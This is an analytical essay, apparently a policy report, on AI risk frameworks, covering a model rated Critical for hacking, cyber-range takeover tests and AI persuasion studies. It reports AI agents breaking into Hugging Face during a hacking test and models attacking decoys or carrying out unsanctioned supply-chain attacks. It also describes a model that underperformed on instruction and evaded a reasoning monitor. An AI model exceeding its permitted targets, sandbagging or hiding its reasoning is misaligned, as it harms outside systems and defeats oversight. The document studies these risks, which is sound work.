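The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It can argue that the rule didn't yet apply in August, when Critical was only a possibility, and that the safeguards existed by the time it confirmed the level. On that reading, OpenAI never had to halt. But a model has an ability before anyone confirms it, so a halt that begins with confirmation gives a company a reason to confirm late. The wording would let a less careful company do this, though OpenAI doesn't appear to have done so, since it published its doubts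 within a day and restricted the work at once.

OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August it promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new text before it released Astra, and it judged the model by the 2025 thresholds.

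The 2025 framework never said what a Critical standard for safeguards was, so OpenAI wrote the standard and decided that it had met it during the same few weeks. It published a long summary of the safeguards but kept the full report internal, partly because the details could help attackers. AI Lab Watch had complained in 2025 that the framework didn't say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so wasn't much of a commitment. The original 2023 framework was more definite. It allowed OpenAI to release a model only if the company rated the risk remaining after safeguards "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that rating was "high" or lower.

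The public model was also much more restricted than the one OpenAI tested for dangerous abilities. Security staff often need to prove that a flaw can be exploited before they can get it fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the standard version completed 2.4% of requests for such proofs, compared with 92% for Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted defenders. In tests with prompts designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms tried to break the whole set of safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure, but OpenAI's own automated attacks found some, which it then addressed. The case for releasing a Critical model therefore depends almost entirely on how well these restrictions hold up against people who have more time than the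 testers had.

### OpenAI's evidence for the Critical rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the model had partly memorised the answers. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that one.

OpenAI then built a second version from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The second set may also have been harder, so memory doesn't necessarily explain the whole difference, but 39% is still the better guide to how Astra handles a flaw it has never seen. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

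Stronger evidence came from two long experiments on widely used products, a browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours. It could not have memorised these attacks, because they relied on previously unknown flaws.

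Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges with real software and hardware, a large improvement on Sol's 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's success rates as 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium and 39% on hard. But neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top "Elite" class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, one with all its protections in place.

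OpenAI called its own browser and operating system "hardened", so the two companies may have used the word differently. Astra may also have had more time or more copies of itself in OpenAI's tests. The threshold requires success against *many* well-protected critical systems, and OpenAI described only two in detail. Its conclusion is reasonable as a precaution, because testers rarely draw out all the capabilities that a determined user could. It is weaker as a measurement, and a company that wanted to rate the same results one level lower could have justified doing so.

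### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a company's network. Getting from the first foothold to full control takes 32 steps, which human professionals need about 20 hours to complete. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Mythos finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next-best model averaged 16.

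OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished the range too, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete a second range, which simulates an industrial control system.

The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy. In the earlier range, the designers had arranged flaws into a path for the attacker to find. For Zero Energy, they designed a network as a careful company might, had its security reviewed, and left no deliberate way in. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards off.

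| | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Route for the attacker | 32 steps, built in | None built in |
| People defending the network | None | None |
| Main model tested | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Complete takeovers | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Time or cost | About 20 hours for a human professional | Median of $168 for a model run |

GPT-6 Astra, the September model, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute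 had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating.

Twelve successes in twelve runs show only, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate on this network is at least 78%, and they don't establish a rate for other networks. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, and repeating the same test can't show how they would have done without it.

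The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation. The AI Security Institute says its ranges have had no defensive software, no people watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds on them might still fail against a defended network. Irregular's results suggest that this matters for Astra. On Irregular's shorter exercises, Astra averaged 100% for finding and exploiting flaws and 100% for simulated network attacks, but 52% for evasion.

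The 20-hour figure comes from the easier range, so it is not a basis for comparing Astra with human professionals on Zero Energy. The two tests do show that the models improved quickly. In April the best model could sometimes follow a prepared route, and by December its successors could reliably find a route that the designers didn't know existed.

### Which known attacker does Astra resemble?

The least alarming comparison is with security-testing tools. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that society absorbed automated flaw-finders because defenders had the same tools as attackers and deeper access to the systems. Astra fits that precedent well when a company's security team uses it and someone checks its work, but less well when it works alone. An ordinary testing tool lists possible flaws, and a skilled person still has to turn that list into a break-in, whereas Astra went from a broad goal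 to a full takeover without a skilled person's help.

A skilled criminal group is closer to what the institute tested, since such groups also break into company networks and take control of them. They then steal data or demand a ransom. An AI-run version of the same crime would do much the same harm to each victim, but there would be more victims, because a gang can attack only as many companies as its skilled members have time for.

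As a rough illustration, suppose that active defenders reduced the model's success rate from nearly 100% to 1%. At $168 per attempt, an attacker would then need about 100 attempts, costing around $16,800, for each success. That is still small next to a million-dollar ransom, and the attempts could run at the same time. The real cost would be higher, because the attacker must first get into each network and then collect the money without being caught, and failed attempts warn other potential victims. This comparison therefore supports a forecast of more frequent but familiar crime, which is what OpenAI's High threshold describes, but it doesn't justify a Critical rating on its own.

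The hacking services of leading states are the best match for the Critical definition. They have the experts and the time to find zero-days in well-protected products. Astra did this for a browser in 41 hours and for an operating system in 12, but it did not solve Irregular's hardest challenges. It can probably do part of a leading service's work, but not the most difficult part.

States also operate under limits that wouldn't apply to everyone who used such a model. A government has to consider retaliation. It also tends to save its zero-days for important targets, because it has few and may lose any it uses. OpenAI's framework calls novel operations "unpredictable and scarce". If a model made zero-days plentiful, attackers could use them on a hospital or a small supplier that no intelligence service would have bothered with. People have lived with state hacking partly because zero-days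 are scarce, so the record of state hacking is a poor guide to what would happen if they weren't.

Past destructive malware, such as NotPetya, which caused $10 billion in damage, helps only in judging how severe an attack could be. OpenAI planned its safeguards around three catastrophes, all of them known kinds of harm: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions.

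The types of attack and harm are familiar, while the autonomy, the price and the possible scale are new. "No ready precedent" is accurate if it means that an unskilled person could soon run an operation that used to need a team of experts, but misleading if it suggests that nobody knows what the damage would look like or how to limit it. Backups still help a company recover files that an AI has destroyed, and dividing a network into separate parts still slows an intruder, although defenders may have to react much faster.

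### The balance between attackers and defenders

The same model can find flaws for attackers or defenders. Which side it helps more depends on who uses it first, whether both sides find the same flaws, and how quickly people install the fixes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has 100 serious flaws and one search with the model finds 40 of them. If defenders search first and fix those 40, an attacker whose search would have found the same 40 finds nothing. If each search instead finds a random 40% of the flaws present, the attacker still finds 24 of the remaining 60. If the attacker searches first, all 40 are available to exploit. Defenders are therefore much better off getting the model a few months before attackers than getting it on the same day.

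Fixing a flaw protects only the people who install the fix. If 30% of customers are slow to update, all 40 flaws remain open on their machines, and attackers can use the published fix to find them. ExploitBench measures this danger by giving the model the fix and testing whether it can write a working exploit. A score of 39% on recent flaws suggests that Astra could shorten the time customers have to update, even if it never found a zero-day.

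OpenAI's response is to give defenders more access than everyone else. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with wider access for defenders to follow through Daybreak Blue. This gives a head start only to the defenders who are admitted. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. A small company with no security staff is probably the least likely to apply for special access or to install updates quickly.

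The head start will also end eventually. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In 2025 such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in the institute's internal tests, and the gap has since narrowed. The institute warns that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability. If the gap were still six months, a downloadable equivalent of Astra would arrive in about March 2027. Defenders would have until then to find and fix the flaws it could exploit, which is little time for hospitals or factories that run old equipment.

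### The Hugging Face incident

The discussion so far has assumed that a person chooses the target. But in the summer of 2026, before the August announcements, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, with no malicious user directing them. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI was running an unreleased model on it, with the usual safeguards switched off to see what the model could do. Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during testing.

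OpenAI says that its normal safeguards would have prevented the break-in. That is reassuring about its products but less so about its testing, because a developer has to switch safeguards off to measure a model's full ability. The model that carried out this first real intrusion of its kind wasn't Astra, and OpenAI hadn't rated it Critical, the level at which OpenAI warns of unprecedented harm in its framework.

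In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had already distinguished a malicious user from a "misaligned" model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, and warned that a model with strong hacking skills might get past the company's own controls. But OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. Afterwards, the company required monitoring for all such runs on its stronger models. When it planned Astra's safeguards, it treated misuse and unauthorised action by the model as the two main routes to harm.

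The incident therefore added a second reference case without replacing the first. A model that attacks the wrong target while trying to pass a test is closer to an employee who exceeds their authority, or to a laboratory accident, than to a criminal. The choice of comparison affects which safeguards make sense. Checking customers' identities and banning suspicious accounts can stop criminals, but do nothing about a model inside the developer's own network. Isolated computers and a quick way to stop the model help in both cases. California's SB 53 fits the second case better, because it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

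Researchers disagree about how likely Astra is to do something similar. OpenAI added decoys to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the systems around the test instead of solving the problem. Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. But in late September the AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

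Both findings can be true, because OpenAI based its decoys on one known incident, and a model may learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target without learning to respect limits in general. The AI Security Institute's finding deserves particular weight because its researchers don't sell the model and looked for a different kind of misbehaviour. The institute had also seen the problem itself. It identified unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, with seven models and 122 runs, and published an incident report.

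Astra also makes such behaviour harder to detect. Developers often watch for trouble by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI admits in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this works less well on Astra than on Sol. In one test, OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor reading only the reasoning caught Sol nearly every time, but Astra in fewer than 11% of cases. When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack the decoys, a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every successful attack.

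Malware can present a similar problem, since much of it checks for signs of analysis and behaves harmlessly if it finds them. Analysts can often get round this by examining the program's code, but developers can't yet determine a model's abilities from its internal workings in the same way. A low score is weaker evidence of safety when a model can hide its ability. OpenAI asked for this behaviour, so the result doesn't show that Astra would hide its abilities unprompted. Still, a developer that relies on test scores to decide when a model is Critical now has to check that the model performed as well as it could.

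### Resilience or non-proliferation

In its public response to the Zero Energy result, the British government treated AI hacking as a more urgent form of an existing problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the country's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. This advice makes sense if the attacks will be of familiar types, and it doesn't depend on keeping the models away from criminals.

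The American government may have gone further. A personal blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), refers to Washington "pulling the plug" on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, and says they returned in July with some form of government involvement. The blogger compares this with counter-proliferation, the effort to stop weapons from spreading. One blog is weak evidence for such a large intervention, and the blogger's comparison doesn't show how officials saw the matter.

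Restricting access works only while few organisations can build such a model and can keep others from stealing or copying it. OpenAI seems to take theft seriously, since it encrypted Astra's stored files and tightened access to them. But neither encryption nor a government order to one company would stop a rival from training its own version. Resilience remains useful even after rivals have such models, but it takes years to build and many organisations have put it off. A government that expects open-weight models to catch up within months has good reason to restrict access for now, mainly to give those organisations time to prepare.

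## Persuasion compared with human persuaders

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all set capability thresholds for hacking, but they disagree on how to treat persuasion. OpenAI began tracking it as a catastrophic risk in 2023 and stopped in April 2025. A few months later, the EU named "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. Since then, researchers have found that chatbots change people's minds more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers, at least in typed conversation.

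Unlike a break-in, persuasion may not harm anyone. Charities, doctors and election campaigns all try to persuade people. We can therefore learn little about an AI's danger by comparing it with a human persuader unless we also know who is persuading whom, of what, and on what scale.

### OpenAI's four levels

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI defined levels of persuasion by the human work that a model could match.

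| Level | The model is as persuasive as | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, because such articles are everywhere |
| Medium | An op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Like hiring a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | No human: it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

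The reasoning behind these levels was mostly about effort. Strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, is rare because it takes a person a lot of work. A model could produce persuasion at any level up to its own with almost no effort.

The scale has a large gap between Medium and High. A champion debater is far more persuasive than a random person but doesn't change a whole country. It is also unclear how anyone would test for High. People who change a country usually have followers, a reputation or an office, and a model talking to strangers in a chat window has none of these. OpenAI wanted the comparison to be empirical but didn't describe an experiment that could be used to make the comparison.

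### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and the EU added it

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, it said that the framework was only for severe harms and that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria. It didn't say which of its five tests persuasion had failed. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. It also cited its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

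Other categories now cover parts of the old one. Social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, falls under a Research Category on long-range autonomy. Deceiving the people or systems that oversee a model falls under a Research Category on undermining safeguards.

The EU's Code of Practice followed in July 2025. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", which can target large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers" (quoted in comments by EPD, 2025). EPD, a European network of democracy organisations, wanted a list of concrete threats to elections, such as personalised AI advertisements and synthetic phone calls that discourage people from voting.

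According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code also expects companies to look for risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. A manipulated election can therefore count as a serious harm under the Code even if nobody dies and no property is damaged. OpenAI and the EU could agree on how persuasive models are and still reach opposite conclusions, because they define severe harm differently.

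OpenAI now follows both definitions. Its 2026 compliance document lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, among its systemic risks. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks (weapons, cyber offence and loss of control) but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It sets three tiers for each of the other risks but none under "Harmful manipulation", although it says there that "this risk tier" may change substantially. This fits poorly with the Code's instruction to define measurable tiers for each risk.

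### Google's and Microsoft's thresholds

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a manipulation threshold in September 2025. Under Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and this is reasonably likely to result in additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Such a model needs a formal safety argument before Google releases it to the public.

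This threshold is hard to apply because its definition includes the harm, and capability thresholds were supposed to spare testers from estimating harm. Google's testers can measure how much a model changes beliefs, but they still have to judge whether severe harm would follow. The framework also doesn't list which contexts count as high-stakes. Google calls the threshold exploratory.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added harmful manipulation to its tracked capabilities in February. It mentions the EU Code and the new American state laws as the occasion for the update. Microsoft rates weapons, hacking and autonomy as low, medium, high or critical, and describes each level. For manipulation, the framework says only that Microsoft is researching how to test models and what level of risk to accept. Microsoft also forbids customers from using its AI services to manipulate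 people.

| Framework | Is manipulation listed? | Level that triggers safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No | None |
| OpenAI's compliance document, 2026 | Yes | None yet |
| Google, 2026 | Yes, as exploratory | Substantial change in beliefs and behaviour, leading to severe harm |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Yes | None yet |

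None of the current documents uses a human persuader as a yardstick. Researchers, however, have used one in increasingly large experiments.

### Debate champions and canvassers against AI

The most thorough comparison is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. They weren't told which they had been talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

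The humans had strong reasons to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a £1,000 prize. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead |
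|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human did better than the AI's average.

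The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

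The result "more persuasive than a debate champion" is narrower than it sounds. The debaters had to type, couldn't paste in prepared text, and couldn't start a reply while waiting for the other person. Those rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a real campaigner could prepare answers in advance or use an AI to draft them. Speaking aloud might also remove some of the AI's advantage, since nobody can take in 300 spoken words instantly. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they were persuading, so the results don't show that an AI can out-persuade someone's doctor or friend.

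### Real donations, and what remained months later

The fourth experiment measured an action. After talking to an AI or one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Giving away a few pence of a bonus is also much easier than setting up a monthly payment from one's own bank account.

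In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated their opinions. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The AI's effect was still larger, but by only 1.5 points. When the donors received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

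So the AI's persuasion lasted at least as well as the humans', though most of it still faded. Anyone comparing AI with canvassers should say when persuasion was measured, because the AI was nearly twice as persuasive in the minutes after the conversation and 1.5 points more persuasive the following autumn.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, participants were paid to have a conversation in which someone tried to change their mind, but ordinary chatbot users mostly ask about other things. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what would happen if a company secretly told its chatbot to promote a political position.

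The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Everyone spent four weeks getting familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, one group's version looked for natural openings to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. For example, it might mention the idea in passing during a conversation about jobs. The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

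| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Time of measurement | End of the eight weeks | Immediately after the conversation |

The one-point result alone is indistinguishable from zero. The evidence that covert persuasion had any effect comes from the broader three-question scale, where the result was barely statistically significant.

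The 21 percentage points are the change in the share of people who supported the payment, so they aren't directly comparable to the points in Hackenburg's study. Many of those people probably needed only a small push to support it. On the underlying five-point scale, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points, or about 12 points if the scale ran from 0 to 100. Hackenburg's AI moved people by 13 points, so the two studies found similar effects for open persuasion.

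Covert persuasion mostly failed to reach people. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the site, but 40% of the group still never encountered it. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, even though the researchers had picked it because it is relevant to everyday subjects like work and money. Other topics would have given the chatbot fewer chances to persuade. Abortion, for example, came up in 0.04% of conversations on the site.

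Lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole result. Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people whom the chatbot did reach was about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. The covert mentions were also shorter, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open chat. Time probably mattered too. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers formed that group after the fact, so this is only a hint.

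Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might change more minds but would probably lose more customers.

The researchers note that the study might understate the danger. They only changed the chatbot's instructions, whereas a determined company could train a model to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content. But most people don't have firm opinions about basic income, and they would probably be harder to persuade on a divisive issue or in a major election.

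### The cost of a changed vote

Karnofsky proposed measuring persuasion by what it costs to change one vote or one action. This lets researchers compare a canvasser, an advertisement and a chatbot directly. It also accounts for the difficulty of getting people to listen, which most experiments remove by paying participants.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods, but they thought campaigns could expand the ordinary methods much more easily. In their experiments, the chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people had seen them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with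 19,145 people that seven newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. More persuasive models should lower the cost per vote, but they don't necessarily make it cheaper to start a conversation.

The cost can be written as a formula. Let *c* be the cost of inviting one person to chat, *e* the share who accept, and *k* the cost of running the conversation. Let *p* be the share of participants whose vote changes at first, and *d* the share of that effect that remains on election day. Then:

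cost per changed vote = (*c* / *e* + *k*) / (*p* × *d*)

This example uses invented costs of 5 cents per invitation and 10 cents per conversation. The 21-point effect comes from Velez and colleagues, and the 15% that remains in the last two rows is roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found after five to ten months.

| Share who accept | Share of the effect that remains | Cost per changed vote |
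|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $0.71 |
| 1% | 100% | $24 |
| 1% | 15% | $162 |
| 0.1% | 15% | $1,590 |

The model is equally persuasive in every row, but the cost rises more than 2,000-fold. The chatbot can look much better or much worse than an ordinary campaign at $100, depending on two numbers that a persuasion test doesn't measure.

Persuasion also depends on the topic. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that a chatbot moved American voters' support for presidential candidates by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, about a third of the 12-point shift on basic income. If *p* were a third as large, the $162 in the table would become $486. The people who accept an invitation to discuss politics may also be the most committed, and so the hardest to persuade.

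People could be even less willing to engage if they dislike being approached by machines. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most studies force people to see the message and leave out whether they consider such outreach legitimate. A campaign that annoys 99 people to talk to one may lose votes that the formula omits.

However, persuaders can partly control decay. A campaign can hold its conversations in the last few days before an election, which brings *d* close to 100%. Persuasion also only has to last until the person acts. The charity's donors gave real money, even though the effect on their generosity had gone a few months later. Likewise, someone who sends their savings to a fraudster doesn't get the money back by regretting it a week later.

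The number of votes available at a given price matters as well as the cost per vote. Ten votes at $1 each would rarely matter, while a million at $162 each would cost $162 million and could decide a national election. A company that already owns a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay for invitations, so its main risks are losing customers and facing a scandal if someone finds out. Its influence is limited by how often users give it an opportunity to persuade them. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%.

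### Does "better than a canvasser" imply catastrophe?

An ordinary canvasser isn't a catastrophic risk, so a somewhat better one is not obviously a catastrophic risk either. The worry has to be about scale. OpenAI made this argument in 2023, and it is still a good one.

Scale alone doesn't show that AI persuasion is more dangerous than human persuasion, because people have limited attention, and a million artificial canvassers would still need people willing to talk to them. In a contested election, both sides can also use the same models, so much of the effect may cancel out. The danger is greater when one side has a much better model, or when nobody is paying to argue the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that the companies supplying the models could decide which positions their models will argue for.

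The argument also needs a path from changed beliefs to severe harm. Even by OpenAI's 2023 definition, the best current result falls well short of the top level. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different human groups. That is impressive, but it is far from convincing almost everyone, and agreeing with a policy in a survey is easier than acting against one's own interests.

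The experiments therefore support conclusions only about persuasion in text. They show that AI can replace skilled people in text-based campaigns, which is a good reason for electoral regulators and charities to pay attention. They don't show how likely a catastrophe is, even though they compared AI with debate champions.

### Can a small average effect still be dangerous?

The opposite inference, that a small effect is harmless, is just as weak. Velez and colleagues say that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Suppose that two million voters in one state use a chatbot and it persuades 0.2% of them to switch from one candidate to the other. Those 4,000 switches would change the margin by 8,000 votes, because each takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

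A model that changes few minds on average could still cause severe harm. In an invented example, misleading chatbots reach 40 million older people during an epidemic and cause one in a hundred to refuse a vaccine. If refusing it adds one percentage point to each person's risk of dying, the result is 400,000 refusals and 4,000 deaths. That meets OpenAI's standard of "thousands", though it might fail the requirement that the harm be new, since people spread vaccine rumours long before chatbots.

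Averages also hide rare cases. About 1,150 people in the covert group completed the final survey. Even if none of them had been drastically affected, the true rate of such effects could be as high as 1 in 380, at 95% confidence. Among ten million users, that would be about 26,000 people. The study was designed to detect a general shift in opinion and could not have detected a chatbot that occasionally talks a vulnerable person into something terrible.

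Studying the average voter is the wrong way to assess some threats. The EU's definition mentions high-stakes decision-makers, and a manipulator who persuaded one central banker or general could do great harm without affecting public opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related concern, that an AI with its own aims might persuade the people whose job is to audit it. In both cases the target is an expert with a duty to be sceptical, and none of these experiments tested such people.

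### Monitoring or a capability threshold?

OpenAI's preference for monitoring has a reasonable basis. A test before release can show that a model is persuasive, but the same ability helps a doctor encourage vaccination and a conspiracy theorist discourage it. The harm depends on who uses the model, how many people they reach and whether anyone argues back, which mostly become clear after release. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) similarly thought OpenAI could reasonably deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service, because the risk is hard to test for in advance and less clear-cut than help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

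Velez and colleagues add that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's output. Independent auditors could ask the same questions every week and look for a sudden political slant. This would be harder if the chatbot personalised its answers to each user, but auditors could set up accounts with different histories.

Monitoring has two serious gaps. OpenAI can watch for misuse of its own products, but nobody can do the same for an open-weight model running on a campaign's own computers. A company also can't be relied on to catch its own misuse, so in the case that Velez and colleagues studied, where the developer is the manipulator, the auditors have to come from outside. Rules about labelling AI content wouldn't help much either, because users already know that they are talking to an AI but don't know that someone has told it what to argue.

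Critics thought OpenAI's decision was a mistake from the start. One told Fortune that it was wrong to downgrade deception when models were becoming more persuasive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but denied that this excused OpenAI. He argued that a model at the old Critical level, able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, would be extremely dangerous, and that the 2025 framework has no threshold that covers it.

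OpenAI's treatment of other risks supports him. In the same document, OpenAI said that none of its models could yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or hacking, even without safeguards, but it tracked both anyway. The modest effects of persuasion so far are a poor reason to ignore stronger versions. OpenAI could also have made persuasion a Research Category, which would have committed it only to developing threat models and tests, and to sharing what it found where feasible. Leaving persuasion off the tracked list was defensible, since nobody had a test that closely followed the potential for harm, but leaving it out of the Research Categories as well is much harder to justify.

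Such research would need different tests from the ones that have received the most attention. Another contest against debaters would mainly confirm that models produce text quickly. It would be more useful to test whether a model can persuade a bank employee to approve a payment that the bank's rules forbid, or a safety reviewer to overlook a fault. Researchers could run both tests on trained professionals this time, using role-played cases with no real victims, and count how many gave in.

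## Autonomous replication compared with worms and epidemics

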